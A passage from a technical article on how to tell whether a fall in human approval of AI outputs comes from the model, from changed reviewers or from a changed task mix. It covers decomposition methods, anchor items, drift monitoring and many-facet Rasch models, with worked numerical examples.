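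| Reference | Composition effect | Rate effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March's rates and March's shares | −13.5 | +1 | +3 |
| March's rates and April's shares | −13.5 | +4 | None |
| April's rates and March's shares | −10.5 | +1 | None |
| Averages of the two months | −12 | +2.5 | None |

A team may also want to know how much of the composition effect comes from reviewers and how much from tasks. In the original example, lenient reviewers' share of the work fell from 70% to 40%, and so did the share of easy tasks. Changing the reviewers first, while each reviewer type keeps its March mix of tasks, lowers approval from 78.5% to 72.7%. Changing the tasks then lowers it to 65%. In this order, reviewers account for 5.8 points of the fall and tasks for 7.7. In the opposite order, reviewers account for 6.3 points and tasks for 7.2. Averaging the two orders, which is also a convention,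 gives about 6 points for reviewers and 7.5 for tasks.

### The Oaxaca–Blinder regression

With ten traits instead of two, most cells would be nearly empty. Economists use a regression version of the decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published independently in 1973 to study wage gaps. A team would fit one linear regression to March's labels and another to April's. Each predicts approval from traits x_j, such as the type of reviewer or the length of the prompt, and estimates a coefficient β_j for each trait. With average coefficients as the reference, the change in approval is

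P′ − P = Σ (x̄′_j − x̄_j)·(β_j + β′_j)/2 + Σ (β′_j − β_j)·(x̄_j + x̄′_j)/2

where x̄_j is the trait's average in March and one of the x_j is a constant equal to 1. Economists call the first sum "explained" and the second "unexplained". Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the result is identical to Kitagawa's when the outcome is yes or no, the only inputs are indicators for the separate cells, and the regression is an ordinary least-squares one. The coefficients are then simply the approval rates in the cells.

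The regression can give wrong results if it has no terms for combinations of traits. In the original example, being strict lowers approval by 15 points on easy tasks and 25 on hard ones. A regression with one term for strictness and one for difficulty can't fit both gaps. Fitted to March's labels, it predicts 66.1% approval for April's mix, but the true figure is 65%. An analyst using this prediction would attribute 1.1 points of the fall to changed rates, although no rate changed.

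### Empty cells and unrecorded traits

Neither method can use a cell that has labels in only one month. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses this problem for prediction models that do worse in a new place. In one example, a model trained on employment data from West Virginia fell from 70% accuracy to 61% in Maryland. The paper compares rates only over a "shared distribution", which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both datasets. For cells, the shared weights are proportional to w_k·w′_k/(w_k + w′_k), so a cell that is empty in either month gets no weight.

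Suppose strict reviewers judged no hard tasks in March, and the other three cells had shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. March's approval would be 83%. With the shared weights it is 80%, and April's rates also give 80%, so there is no sign of a change in rates. The remaining 15 points, from 80% to April's 65%, come mostly from the new cell. The method counts them as a change of mix, but nobody knows how many hard tasks strict reviewers would have approved in March. If they would have approved 60% then and approve 45% now because the model got worse, the calculation would give the same result.

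Small cells cause a milder version of this problem. If the team has 1,000 independent labels a month in the original example, only 100 of March's labels come from strict reviewers of hard tasks. Standardising to April's shares gives those 100 labels 40% of the weight. The estimated improvement of 3 points then has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 points using March's shares. Repeated labels from the same reviewers would make both standard errors larger.

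Traits that the team never recorded are a bigger problem. If the team in the original example knows which tasks are hard but not which reviewers are strict, it sees approval fall from 85.7% to 82.5% on easy tasks and from 61.7% to 53.3% on hard ones. Kitagawa's formula then attributes 8 points of the overall fall to the mix and 5.5 to changed rates, when the true figures are 13.5 and zero. A negative rate effect therefore doesn't prove that the model got worse. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the regression method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the unexplained part includes the effects of unobserved factors.

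### Traits that the model itself affects

Standardising by more traits isn't always an improvement. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of short outputs and 60% of long ones, and an update makes the model ramble, raising the share of long outputs from 20% to 70%. Approval falls from 76% to 66%. Standardising by length removes this fall, even though the update made the outputs worse.

Length here is a mediator, a step through which the update affects approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a contraceptive pill that promotes blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots. To find the pill's overall effect, researchers shouldn't hold pregnancy fixed. The team can't tell from the data alone whether a trait is a mediator or an outside influence, because both can produce identical tables, so it has to know how the trait came about.

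Whether to hold task difficulty fixed depends on why it changed. If a new customer happens to arrive with hard tasks, the team should hold it fixed. If users bring harder tasks because an update improved the model, the choice also depends on what the team wants to measure. Measuring capability still requires a fixed set of tasks, but a team that wants the update's total effect on approval should include the change in task mix.

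### Coding agents and merged pull requests

Pull requests provide a large public record of approval by task type. Each one is a proposed change to a software project's code, which the maintainers either merge or reject. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests written by five AI agents. Maintainers merged 82.1% of those that changed documentation but 66.1% of those that added features. The agents also did different mixes of work. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's.

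Over 32 weeks, the merge rate of one agent, Devin, rose from about 60% to about 80%, while the share of its work spent on new features rose by 9.8 points. Pinna and colleagues suggest that the improvement may therefore understate Devin's real gain, since features are harder. This depends on what the features replaced. If they replaced documentation, the change of mix would have lowered Devin's merge rate by about 1.6 points, assuming average rates. But maintainers merged only 45.6% of Devin's bug fixes. If features replaced those, and maintainers merged Devin's features at close to the average rate, the change of mix would have raised its merge rate by about 2 points. Both effects are small next to a rise of 20 points, so task type probably explains little of it.

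Differences between projects could explain more of the difference in acceptance rates, because each project has its own maintainers and Pinna and colleagues did not adjust for which projects the pull requests came from. They also acknowledge that documentation may be accepted more often because maintainers check it less strictly, which would be a difference in judging rather than quality.

Acceptance rates can also depend on which outputs are counted. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found high acceptance for documentation, but its average for Copilot was 45%, compared with the 68% that Pinna and colleagues found. Pinna and colleagues included only closed pull requests on which someone other than the creator had commented or left a review, which may explain some of the difference.

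### Who was programming at the weekend

The 2022 GitHub Copilot study was an early attempt to separate the effect of who the users were from the effect of their circumstances. American users accepted about 2 percentage points more of the suggestions at weekends and on weekday evenings than during working hours. The model is long out of date, but the researchers used a single fixed version throughout, so an update can't explain the difference.

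To explain the difference, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* fitted a linear regression with three inputs: how concentrated the user's activity was on weekdays compared with other users' activity, whether the suggestion came on a weekday, and what share of the user's activity fell on that kind of day. A second regression did the same for working hours.

| Input | Weekdays | Working hours |
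|---|---|---|
| Kind of user | −3.5 points | −3.6 points |
| Actual time of the suggestion | −0.4 points | −0.1 points |
| Usual time for this user | +2.1 points | +1.9 points |

In the table, the first input of the weekday regression is labeled "weekend user", which would mean that weekend programmers accept less. But according to the caption, the input measures how much of a user's activity falls on weekdays, so the negative number means that weekday programmers accept less. The caption is almost certainly right, because it fits both the overall rates and the regression for working hours, where the input is labeled "work hour user".

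On that reading, users who do the largest share of their programming on weekdays accept about 3.5 points less than those who do the smallest share, other things being equal. Acceptance depends on whether the user normally programs at that time. The day itself hardly matters, and the coefficient for working hours is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For someone who does 95% of their programming on weekdays, the regression predicts acceptance 1.5 points higher on a weekday than at a weekend (−0.4 + 2.1 × 0.90). For someone who does only 30% of it on weekdays, it predicts acceptance 1.2 points lower on a weekday.

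The higher weekend rate therefore looks like a composition effect. But the regression can't show why habitual weekend programmers accept a larger share of suggestions, because it doesn't control for the kind of project or the programming language. These programmers may be more lenient, or Copilot's suggestions may be better for their projects. They may also use more JavaScript or Python, which had higher acceptance rates than some other languages. An office worker who programs on a Sunday may also be fixing something urgent and unfamiliar. In the terms used here, "kind of user" could reflect differences in severity, task offset or output quality.

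The researchers warn against relying on a single overall acceptance rate. They recommend breaking the rate down by groups such as language and location, and not releasing a change that raises the overall rate but makes some groups worse off. They also point out that splitting each suggestion in half and showing the halves in sequence would probably turn one acceptance into two with few extra rejections, which would raise the rate without benefiting the user.

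### Predicting acceptance from a developer's history

More recent work predicts individual decisions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, used about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. They trained a small neural network on the earliest 80% of the data to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. The network was right 92.2% of the time on later data with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections.

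They then removed one input at a time. Removing the developer's recent acceptance rate lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing the project's acceptance rate lowered it by only 0.8. This fits the Copilot finding that who is judging matters a great deal, but the result has the same limitation. A developer's past acceptance rate reflects their strictness, the work they do and how well the model handles that work, and it can improve predictions without showing how much each factor contributes.

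Jiang and colleagues found that whether a suggestion came on a workday made no significant difference. This doesn't contradict the Copilot study, because they counted a difference as significant only if it was also fairly large, and a gap of about 2 points in acceptance would not have qualified.

The most important input was the version of the code editor. Removing it lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions. The company wouldn't disclose which model produced each suggestion but confirmed that newer editors tended to go with newer models. Its explanation is that programming libraries had changed while the model's training data had not, so the suggestions became less useful. That would be a real decline in quality. But the editor version also depends on the date and on who upgrades, so the developers on old versions may have been people who accept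 more suggestions anyway. Comparing the same developers before and after they upgraded would rule out that explanation, though their work could still have changed.

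## Anchor items and overlapping assignments

Comparing the same reviewers before and after a change works only if some of them stay. If a supplier replaces its whole team and the new team judges only new outputs, no number of labels can show whether the new reviewers are stricter or the outputs are worse.

The proof is short. Suppose every reviewer has a decisiveness of 1, so the log-odds of approval are q − s − h. Add any number c to the quality of every April output, and the same c to the severity of every April reviewer. The log-odds are now

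(q + c) − (s + c) − h = q − s − h

and every April label is exactly as probable as before. March's labels involve none of these outputs or reviewers, so their probabilities don't change either. (If reviewers differ in decisiveness, the same thing happens when each one's severity rises by b·c.)

In the opening case, a drop in quality and an equal rise in reviewer severity explain April's 70% approval rate equally well. A team needs a reason from outside the labels to believe one explanation over the other.

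Comparisons have a similar problem, even though reviewer severity cancels out. If new reviewers see only new pairs, doubling their decisiveness b and halving every quality gap leaves the product of the two unchanged. A win rate that drifts towards 50% could therefore mean that reviewers became less decisive or the two models became more alike.

### Linked designs

The remedy is to give both groups some of the same outputs. In a linked design, shared items connect all the reviewers, so the team can compare their severities. A graph of the design has a point for each reviewer and each output, and a line for each judgment. If two sets of severity and quality values predict the same labels, then for each judgment, the reviewer's severity and the output's quality must differ between the sets by the same amount. Changing one value by c therefore requires changing every value connected to it by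 c. If paths connect all the points, every value shifts by c, which moves the zero of the scale but leaves all comparisons unchanged. If the graph has two separate pieces, each can shift by a different amount, so the labels cannot determine how reviewers in one piece compare with those in the other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) proves the equivalent result for leaderboards of AI agents, where a score depends on both the model and the software around it.

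Pairwise comparisons need to be connected too. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a judge who compares items 1, 2 and 3 with one another, and items 4, 5 and 6 with one another, but never across the two groups. Raising the judge's scores equally for the first group and lowering them equally for the second changes none of the predicted choices, so other judges' comparisons have to link the groups.

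One shared output is enough to link two reviewers mathematically, but the link is only as precise as the labels used to make it. The choice of shared outputs also matters. Many teams send doubtful cases to a second reviewer, but these make a poor link because they are the cases the first reviewer found hard.

Assigning hard tasks to strict experts mixes the effects of reviewer strictness and task difficulty. Suppose general reviewers judge only easy tasks and approve 80% of outputs, while experts judge only hard tasks and approve 55%. The 25-point gap could come entirely from strictness or entirely from difficulty. Approval rates can also mislead when both groups judge some tasks of each kind. If everyone approves 90% of outputs on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, a reviewer with two-thirds easy tasks approves 80% overall and an expert with one-third approves 70%. The expert looks stricter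 by 0.54 in log-odds, and a team that adjusts for this apparent strictness will overestimate the model's quality on hard tasks.

Random assignment prevents this, but a team may not want general reviewers to judge specialist work because they would miss errors. It can instead have the experts also judge a random sample of the easy tasks. This shows how much stricter the experts are than the general reviewers on easy tasks, but the team must assume the difference is about the same on hard ones.

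In the most thorough linked design, called fully crossed, every reviewer judges every output. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Too Late to Prune* to study whether the timing of AI help affects creative work. Four experts scored every product proposal from 148 teams without knowing what help each team had. A harsh expert lowers every team's average by the same amount, so the differences between teams don't change. The experts agreed only modestly, but this noise favoured no group, because the researchers had assigned the timing at random.

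Crossing requires four labels per output in that design. When reviewers give approvals instead of ratings, severity also cancels exactly only if approval rates are compared in log-odds. A panel stricter by 0.54 log-odds would lower approval rates of 95% and 80% to 92% and 70%, widening the gap from 15 to 22 percentage points.

### How a new reviewer hid an improvement

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, give a good example of what a link can reveal. Between March and August 2026, a recruitment firm had people score 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. They scored the recordings in 14 batches against nine criteria, which the researchers combined into an index. Reviewer A worked on every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May, scored roughly half of each batch from then on, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

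From 9 May to 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, but by 0.48 after adjustment for who did the scoring. B's arrival had lowered the raw average by 0.34, so the firm could easily have concluded that months of engineering had achieved very little. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, also improved steadily.

The adjustment compares the two reviewers' averages within each batch, so it assumes that neither reviewer got harder interviews than the other. It also assumes that B was stricter than A by a constant amount, which was roughly true. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine batches they shared, which is more variation than chance would produce, but it showed no trend. The gap differed far more between criteria. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter on the agent's reply delays, but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and flagged fewer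 critical failures than A did, so a single severity number for B would be wrong for most of these purposes.

Overlap between A and B can't reveal a drift that both reviewers share. If both became more lenient over the summer, that would produce the same rise in the adjusted scores. Zhang and Esposito had to assume that this didn't happen. They had some support from outside the ratings, because complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues. A more direct test would be for A and B to score some of the March recordings again in August.

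### A four-step separation

A team also needs old outputs to explain a fall in approval when reviewers, tasks and model have all changed. If it saved the old model's outputs and can still run that model, it can change one factor at a time.

| Reviewers | Outputs | Tasks | Approval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old model | Old | 80% | |
| New | The same outputs | Old | 70% | −10, from reviewers |
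| New | Old model, newly run | New | 63% | −7, from tasks |
| New | New model | New | 67% | +4, from the model |

Approval fell by 13 points overall, even though the new model is better than the old one. The new reviewers should see all three groups of outputs mixed in random order, with nothing to indicate which model wrote each one. Otherwise fatigue, or a belief that newer models are better, could bias the differences in approval.

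The 7 points for tasks combine any loss of output quality with any rise in the task offset, h. As with severity, the labels alone can't separate the two, because adding c to both q and h on the new tasks leaves every label unchanged. Separating them requires an outside measure of quality, such as known answers.

The old model must also be unchanged. The interviewing agent in Zhang and Esposito's study ran on models with fixed version names, but they point out that a vendor can change what it serves under the same name. A team that relies on a vendor's model may therefore be able to repeat the second row of the table but not the third.

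The order of the steps is partly a choice. In log-odds, the changes are −0.54 for reviewers, −0.32 for tasks and +0.18 for the model. If these add up, the old reviewers would have approved about 74.5% of the old model's outputs on the new tasks. Changing the tasks first would then give −5.5 points for tasks and −11.5 for reviewers. If the old reviewers judged both models on the old tasks, the model's gain would be 2.7 points, not 4. These differences arise only because a given change in log-odds changes the approval rate by fewer points when the rate is high.

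The order matters more if the new reviewers are strict about some tasks and not others. Suppose a few old reviewers are still available and approve 65% of the old model's outputs on the new tasks. Changing the tasks first and then the reviewers attributes −15 points to tasks and −2 to reviewers. Both sets of figures are correct. They differ because the new reviewers are much stricter than the old ones on old tasks but barely stricter on new tasks. The team could average the two orders, as in the Kitagawa decomposition, but it would learn more from reporting both. If no old reviewers are left, the team can't check how much the order matters.

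The team needs only the last two rows to decide whether to keep the update. These rows compare both models under current conditions and require no old labels.

### Repeated comparisons and old exam papers

A team can continuously check for changes in judging by using anchor items, which are fixed outputs or comparisons that reviewers judge again in later batches. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar in their 2020 work on summaries. They worried that reviewers' criteria would shift as new people joined and existing reviewers gained experience, so in most batches they included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written reference summaries. The baseline's win rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

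This is more reassuring about the reviewers' criteria than about their decisiveness. One of the project's baseline models beat the reference summaries 43% of the time. If reviewers became half as decisive, and the quality gap were the same in every comparison, that rate would move only to about 46%. A change in severity would not affect the rate at all. That was fine for this project, which trained on comparisons, but a team that collects approvals would also need single outputs as anchors.

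Each reviewer also got about 10–20% of their comparisons from a shared pool, although most comparisons went to only one person. The shared pool allows comparison between reviewers with little extra labeling. Someone who judges 500 comparisons would see 50 to 100 shared ones, which is too few to measure a small difference for that person but useful across a whole team. Stiennon and colleagues used the disagreements as feedback to help reviewers improve. That is sensible training, but an item used for feedback is no longer a clean test of drift.

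Testing organisations have a similar problem when they put scores from two versions of an exam on one scale, which they call equating. They include some of the same questions, the anchor, in both versions. If the group taking the second version does better on the anchor, it is probably more able, and the testers can allow for that when they compare the difficulty of the other questions. With essays, the markers may also have become stricter. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes the usual check, trend scoring, in which markers on the second occasion rescore answers from the first.

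Including written answers in the anchor can be worse than leaving them out if nobody rescores them. Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, found large errors when the anchor included written answers that nobody had rescored. An anchor of only multiple-choice questions was less biased over the range where most people scored, though still off by more than half a point. When markers rescored the written answers, using one marker gave similar results to using two.

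An AI developer makes the same mistake if it runs a fixed set of 500 prompts every month and compares April's approval rate with March's. April's reviewers never judged March's outputs, so a change in reviewer strictness will look like a change in the model.

Random assignment can sometimes replace the anchor. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found similar error whether they used a rescored anchor or equivalent groups, in which comparable sets of people take different versions of the test. A developer could likewise split incoming work at random between old and new reviewers for a few weeks. No output would need two labels, but the supplier would have to keep the old reviewers during those weeks.

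The choice of which old outputs to review again can make reviewers seem to have changed when they haven't. Donoghue and Sgammato mention designs that take an equal number from each score category, and others that keep the original proportions. Suppose reviewers approved 80% of March's outputs, then review them all again with the same standards but slight inconsistency. They approve 90% of those they approved before and 40% of those they rejected, so overall approval is still 80%. But in a sample with equal numbers of approvals and rejections, approval rises from 50% to 65%, and the reviewers seem to have become more lenient. Giving the two groups their original weights of 80% and 20% brings the second approval rate back to 80%. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, examine how the choice of papers affects such statistics.

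### Hidden repeats

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of academic writing, shows how to repeat items without the reviewer knowing. Two people labelled 1,000 uses of "rather than" as annoying or legitimate, in two batches. In each batch, 40 items from early in each person's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers. One person gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other to 67.

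That is a fair amount of inconsistency, but the changes had little net direction. The first person changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using self-consistency to monitor people who compare outputs, because there is often no true answer to check them against. Self-consistency is a good measure of care, but to measure drift in approval, the team also needs the net direction of the changes.

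The second person's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, but was flat within each batch. The repeats couldn't test this jump because they came from the same batch as the originals. The mix of papers also differed somewhat between the batches, so drift may not explain the whole jump. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have helped to show how much of it was drift.

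Random order gives some protection when judging drifts. If good and bad outputs, or old and new models, are spread evenly through the sequence, a reviewer who gets stricter will lower approval for all of them. For this reason, Zamaraeva and colleagues trust their comparisons between groups of papers more than the absolute rates.

### How many labels a check needs

Most anchor sets are probably too small to detect modest changes. For two batches of independent labels with approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each is about

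n = 7.85·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting a 3-point fall from 70% approval takes about 3,800 labels per period, while detecting a 10-point fall takes about 350. In the four-step example, confirming the new model's 4-point gain would take about 2,200 labels for each model.

Judging the same outputs in both periods can reduce the number of outputs needed, because differences between outputs no longer affect the comparison. Suppose a fifth of the labels change between periods, which is about the share that changed among Zamaraeva and colleagues' hidden repeats. Detecting a net fall of 3 points then takes about 1,750 outputs, each judged in both periods, and detecting a fall of 10 points takes about 155. The reduction may be smaller with two different groups of reviewers, who will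 usually disagree with each other more than one person does with themselves.

The team needs even more labels because labels from the same reviewer aren't independent. If each reviewer gives m labels, and differences between reviewers account for a share ρ of the variation, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In Zhang and Esposito's data, reviewer identity explained about 15% of the variation in the index. With that value and 50 labels per reviewer, the multiplier is 8.35, so detecting a 10-point fall would take about 2,900 labels from 58 reviewers in each period. Ten reviewers could never provide enough, however many labels each gave, because their labels would be equivalent to at most 10/0.15, or about 67, independent ones.

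For critical failures, the reviewer's identity explained only about 0.5% of the variation, which gives a multiplier of 1.2. Both figures come from just three reviewers, so a team should estimate ρ from its own labels.

Clustering matters much less if each reviewer judges equal numbers of outputs from both models, since a strict reviewer then lowers both models' approval rates. When comparing old and new reviewers, the team needs only the difference between these particular people to explain April's fall. If it also wants to predict how the supplier's next recruits will judge, it has to treat these reviewers as a sample, and adding reviewers then helps more than adding labels.

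Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. A team that tests every weekly batch at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the tests are independent. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) ran a conventional test on AI judges, repeating it after every new anchor score. In streams of 1,200 items where nothing had changed, the test raised an alarm 75% of the time. Li's alternative accumulates evidence and raises an alarm only when the evidence crosses a threshold. The threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 10%, however often the team checks.

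Li also shows that with too few anchors, the method can miss a change in the judge or attribute it to the product. A switch to a newer version of the judge raised scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 human-labeled anchors and one re-scored for every five items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 items, it detected the switch in four. When Li made the judge much harsher instead, detection with the smaller anchor set was so slow that the alarm for the product usually went off first, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

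### How anchors fail

Reviewers who remember an anchor item may repeat their earlier label, which makes their standards look more stable than they are. They may also take more care than usual over an anchor if they suspect it is a test. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried two kinds of check question on 90 paid reviewers. The first kind contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option, and the second looked like an ordinary comparison but had a clear winner. Mistakes on the second kind were a better sign of poor work elsewhere.

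Anchor items with clear answers are good for catching carelessness but poor at catching a change in severity, because stricter reviewers mainly reject more of the borderline outputs. By the formula above, detecting a rise of 0.54 in severity takes about 220 labels per period with anchors that start at 50% approval and about 900 with anchors that start at 95%. A team that wants to detect both carelessness and changes in severity therefore needs both clear and borderline anchors.

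Anchors also become outdated. An answer that correctly names a country's president becomes wrong after the next election, and reviewers are then right to reject it. Style can become dated too, so an output that seemed impressive in March may look clumsy in June beside a better model's outputs. Crowd workers similarly gave GPT-2's stories lower relevance scores when they saw them next to human-written ones. Approval of the anchors would then fall, though reviewers might be no stricter with new outputs. Li notes that if the standard for quality itself changes, a gap between the judge and the old human labels becomes weaker evidence of judge drift until the team refreshes the anchors.

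The team should replace anchors a few at a time and have the same reviewers judge old and new ones together, so that each set links to the next. Each link adds some error, so comparisons across longer periods are less precise. For example, if each link has a standard error of 1.5 points, a chain of four independent links has a standard error of 3 points.

Drift is hardest to notice when it affects only new kinds of output that the anchors don't include. Suppose all the anchors are short answers. New reviewers judge these as the old ones did, but their approval rate for long reports is 15 percentage points lower. If reports make up 40% of April's outputs, overall approval falls by 6 points while approval of the anchors doesn't change, and the team will probably blame the model. A single reviewer can drift in a similar way. One of the two people in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study began to notice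 particular patterns of wording that hadn't stood out at first.

Adding long reports to the anchor set will let the team detect any later change in how people judge them. It won't show how March's reviewers would have judged them, unless some of those reviewers are still available to label them. Without them, the team has only new reviewers judging a new kind of output, and the labels can't separate severity toward reports from the quality of the reports, because raising the severity and every report's quality by the same amount c leaves the probability of every label unchanged.

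## Statistical models of reviewer severity

When shared outputs link the reviewers, a statistical model can estimate each reviewer's severity at once and adjust each output's score for the people who judged it. Testing organisations have long used such models when marking essays and spoken answers. The most common is the many-facet Rasch model. A facet is anything that affects the rating and has its own term in the model, such as the reviewer or the scoring criterion.

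### From approvals to ordered ratings

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the original model in 1960 for exam questions with right and wrong answers. It makes the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. For approvals, output quality replaces ability, and the model subtracts the reviewer's severity as well as the task offset:

log-odds of approval = q − s − h

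This is the approval formula from earlier with every reviewer's decisiveness, b, set to 1.

A rating scale needs one equation for each step up the scale. When reviewer j rates output n on criterion i,

ln[P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = q_n − s_j − d_i − τ_k

Here q_n is the output's quality and s_j is the reviewer's severity. The term d_i is larger for criteria on which high ratings are harder to get, and the threshold τ_k is larger when the step from rating k − 1 to rating k is harder. A team can also subtract a task offset. With only two possible ratings there is one step, and the equation reduces to the one for approvals.

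Suppose a scale runs from 1 to 3, with thresholds of −1 and 1 and a single criterion. If an output's quality exceeds the reviewer's severity by 0.5, the log-odds are 1.5 for a 2 over a 1 and −0.5 for a 3 over a 2. The chances of a 1, 2 and 3 are then 12%, 55% and 33%, and the average score is 2.21. If a reviewer one unit more severe scores the same output, the chances are 33%, 55% and 12%, and the average is 1.79.

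Some versions give each reviewer separate thresholds, which allows for people who avoid the ends of the scale. If a reviewer's thresholds are −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1, the share of middle ratings rises from 58% to 79% for an output whose quality equals the reviewer's severity. *VetScore* (2026) uses this version to combine people's ratings of how harmful wrong claims about animal health could be.

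Adding the same constant to every quality and severity still leaves every probability unchanged, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies. One option is to make the severities sum to zero. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* instead fixes the distribution of ability in its model of student essays.

The choice of constraint matters if a team fits March's and April's labels separately. Whether the April pool is uniformly stricter or quality has really fallen, the change will look like a fall in quality if severities sum to zero in each month, and like a stricter pool if average quality is zero in each month. To tell the two apart, the team has to fit both months together, with shared outputs linking them.

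### Equal averages from different reviewers

Suppose two groups of reviewers use the three-point scale. On shared outputs with a quality of 0, the strict group's ratings average 1.79 and the lenient group's average 2.21, so the model estimates their severities as 0.5 and −0.5. Four strict reviewers then rate output A and four lenient ones rate output B, and both outputs average 2.

The quality estimate is the value at which the expected total of the ratings equals the actual total. On this scale, the expected rating is 2 when quality equals severity. Output A's adjusted quality is therefore 0.5 and output B's is −0.5. The expected rating from a reviewer of average severity is 2.21 for A and 1.79 for B, although the two outputs have equal raw averages.

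The difference of 1 has a standard error of about 1.1, even if the severities are known exactly. The adjustment removes a bias, but four ratings per output are too few to show which output is better. A team would learn more by averaging adjusted scores over hundreds of outputs.

### Partial pooling for reviewers with few labels

Severity estimates for new reviewers are unreliable. Someone who rejects all of their first five outputs gets an infinite severity, because no finite value makes five rejections certain. Partial pooling avoids this by shrinking each estimate towards the average, as HUMAINE's model did for demographic groups. It assumes that severities follow a distribution, usually a normal one, whose spread the model estimates from all the reviewers. If severities average zero, the pooled estimate is roughly

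pooled estimate = raw estimate × ω² / (ω² + v)

where ω² is the variance of severity across reviewers and v is the squared standard error of this reviewer's raw estimate.

Suppose ω is 0.5, and a new reviewer approves 5 of 10 outputs when a typical reviewer would approve 73%. The raw severity estimate is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.63, and pooling reduces it to 0.38. If the reviewer instead approves 100 of 200 such outputs, the standard error falls to 0.14 and the pooled estimate is 0.93. The large reduction after only ten outputs makes sense for one newcomer, who is more likely to be fairly typical than to be as strict as the raw estimate.

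Pulling every reviewer's estimated severity toward one shared average works badly when a supplier replaces its whole team with stricter people. If every new reviewer's severity is really 1.0 but the model treats each as 0.38, much of the remaining 0.62 will look like worse outputs. Giving old and new reviewers separate averages, each estimated from the data, can reduce this problem.

Partial pooling can also hide the fact that reviewers have no outputs in common. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents, each of which combines a language model with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and prompts. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold. Differences between scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability across all the runs, but only 14% in a subset of 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, with a wide interval of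 2% to 39% for the second figure. Bulut points out that when a run is the only evidence about both its model and its scaffold, the assumed distributions mostly determine how much of the result is attributed to each. The same would happen if each reviewer judged a separate set of outputs, and the software would still report their severities without a warning.

A very small pool creates a different problem, because it is hard to estimate how much severity varies from only a few reviewers. For panels of around five, *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) recommends giving each reviewer an independent prior instead of estimating a shared distribution.

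### Fifteen reviewers and nineteen summarisers

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet model to 6,312 ratings from the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues. Fifteen trained reviewers scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, which the paper treats as systems. Most were language models, and the others included human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

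Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on 371 summaries that at least two people had rated. They used weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy, even though pairs gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time. These values are low partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale, and two people who give almost everything a 7 will often agree by chance.

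The model showed clear differences between reviewers. Three were consistently lenient and three mostly strict. One of the strict ones, Reviewer 10, also kept to the middle of the scale far more than the others.

The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems. By raw average score, T5 was the best language model, followed by a model trained on reference summaries of the same kind of news article and then a model trained with human feedback. After adjustment, that human-feedback model and a smaller one ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresented the systems because some had lenient reviewers and others had unusually harsh ones.

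Their description of the data makes this explanation doubtful. Most reviewers rated all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so their severity largely cancels when systems are compared, as in a fully crossed design. Correcting for it should therefore barely change the ranking. Harsh reviewers could have hurt one system more than another only if they skipped some of the summaries or were harsher towards some systems.

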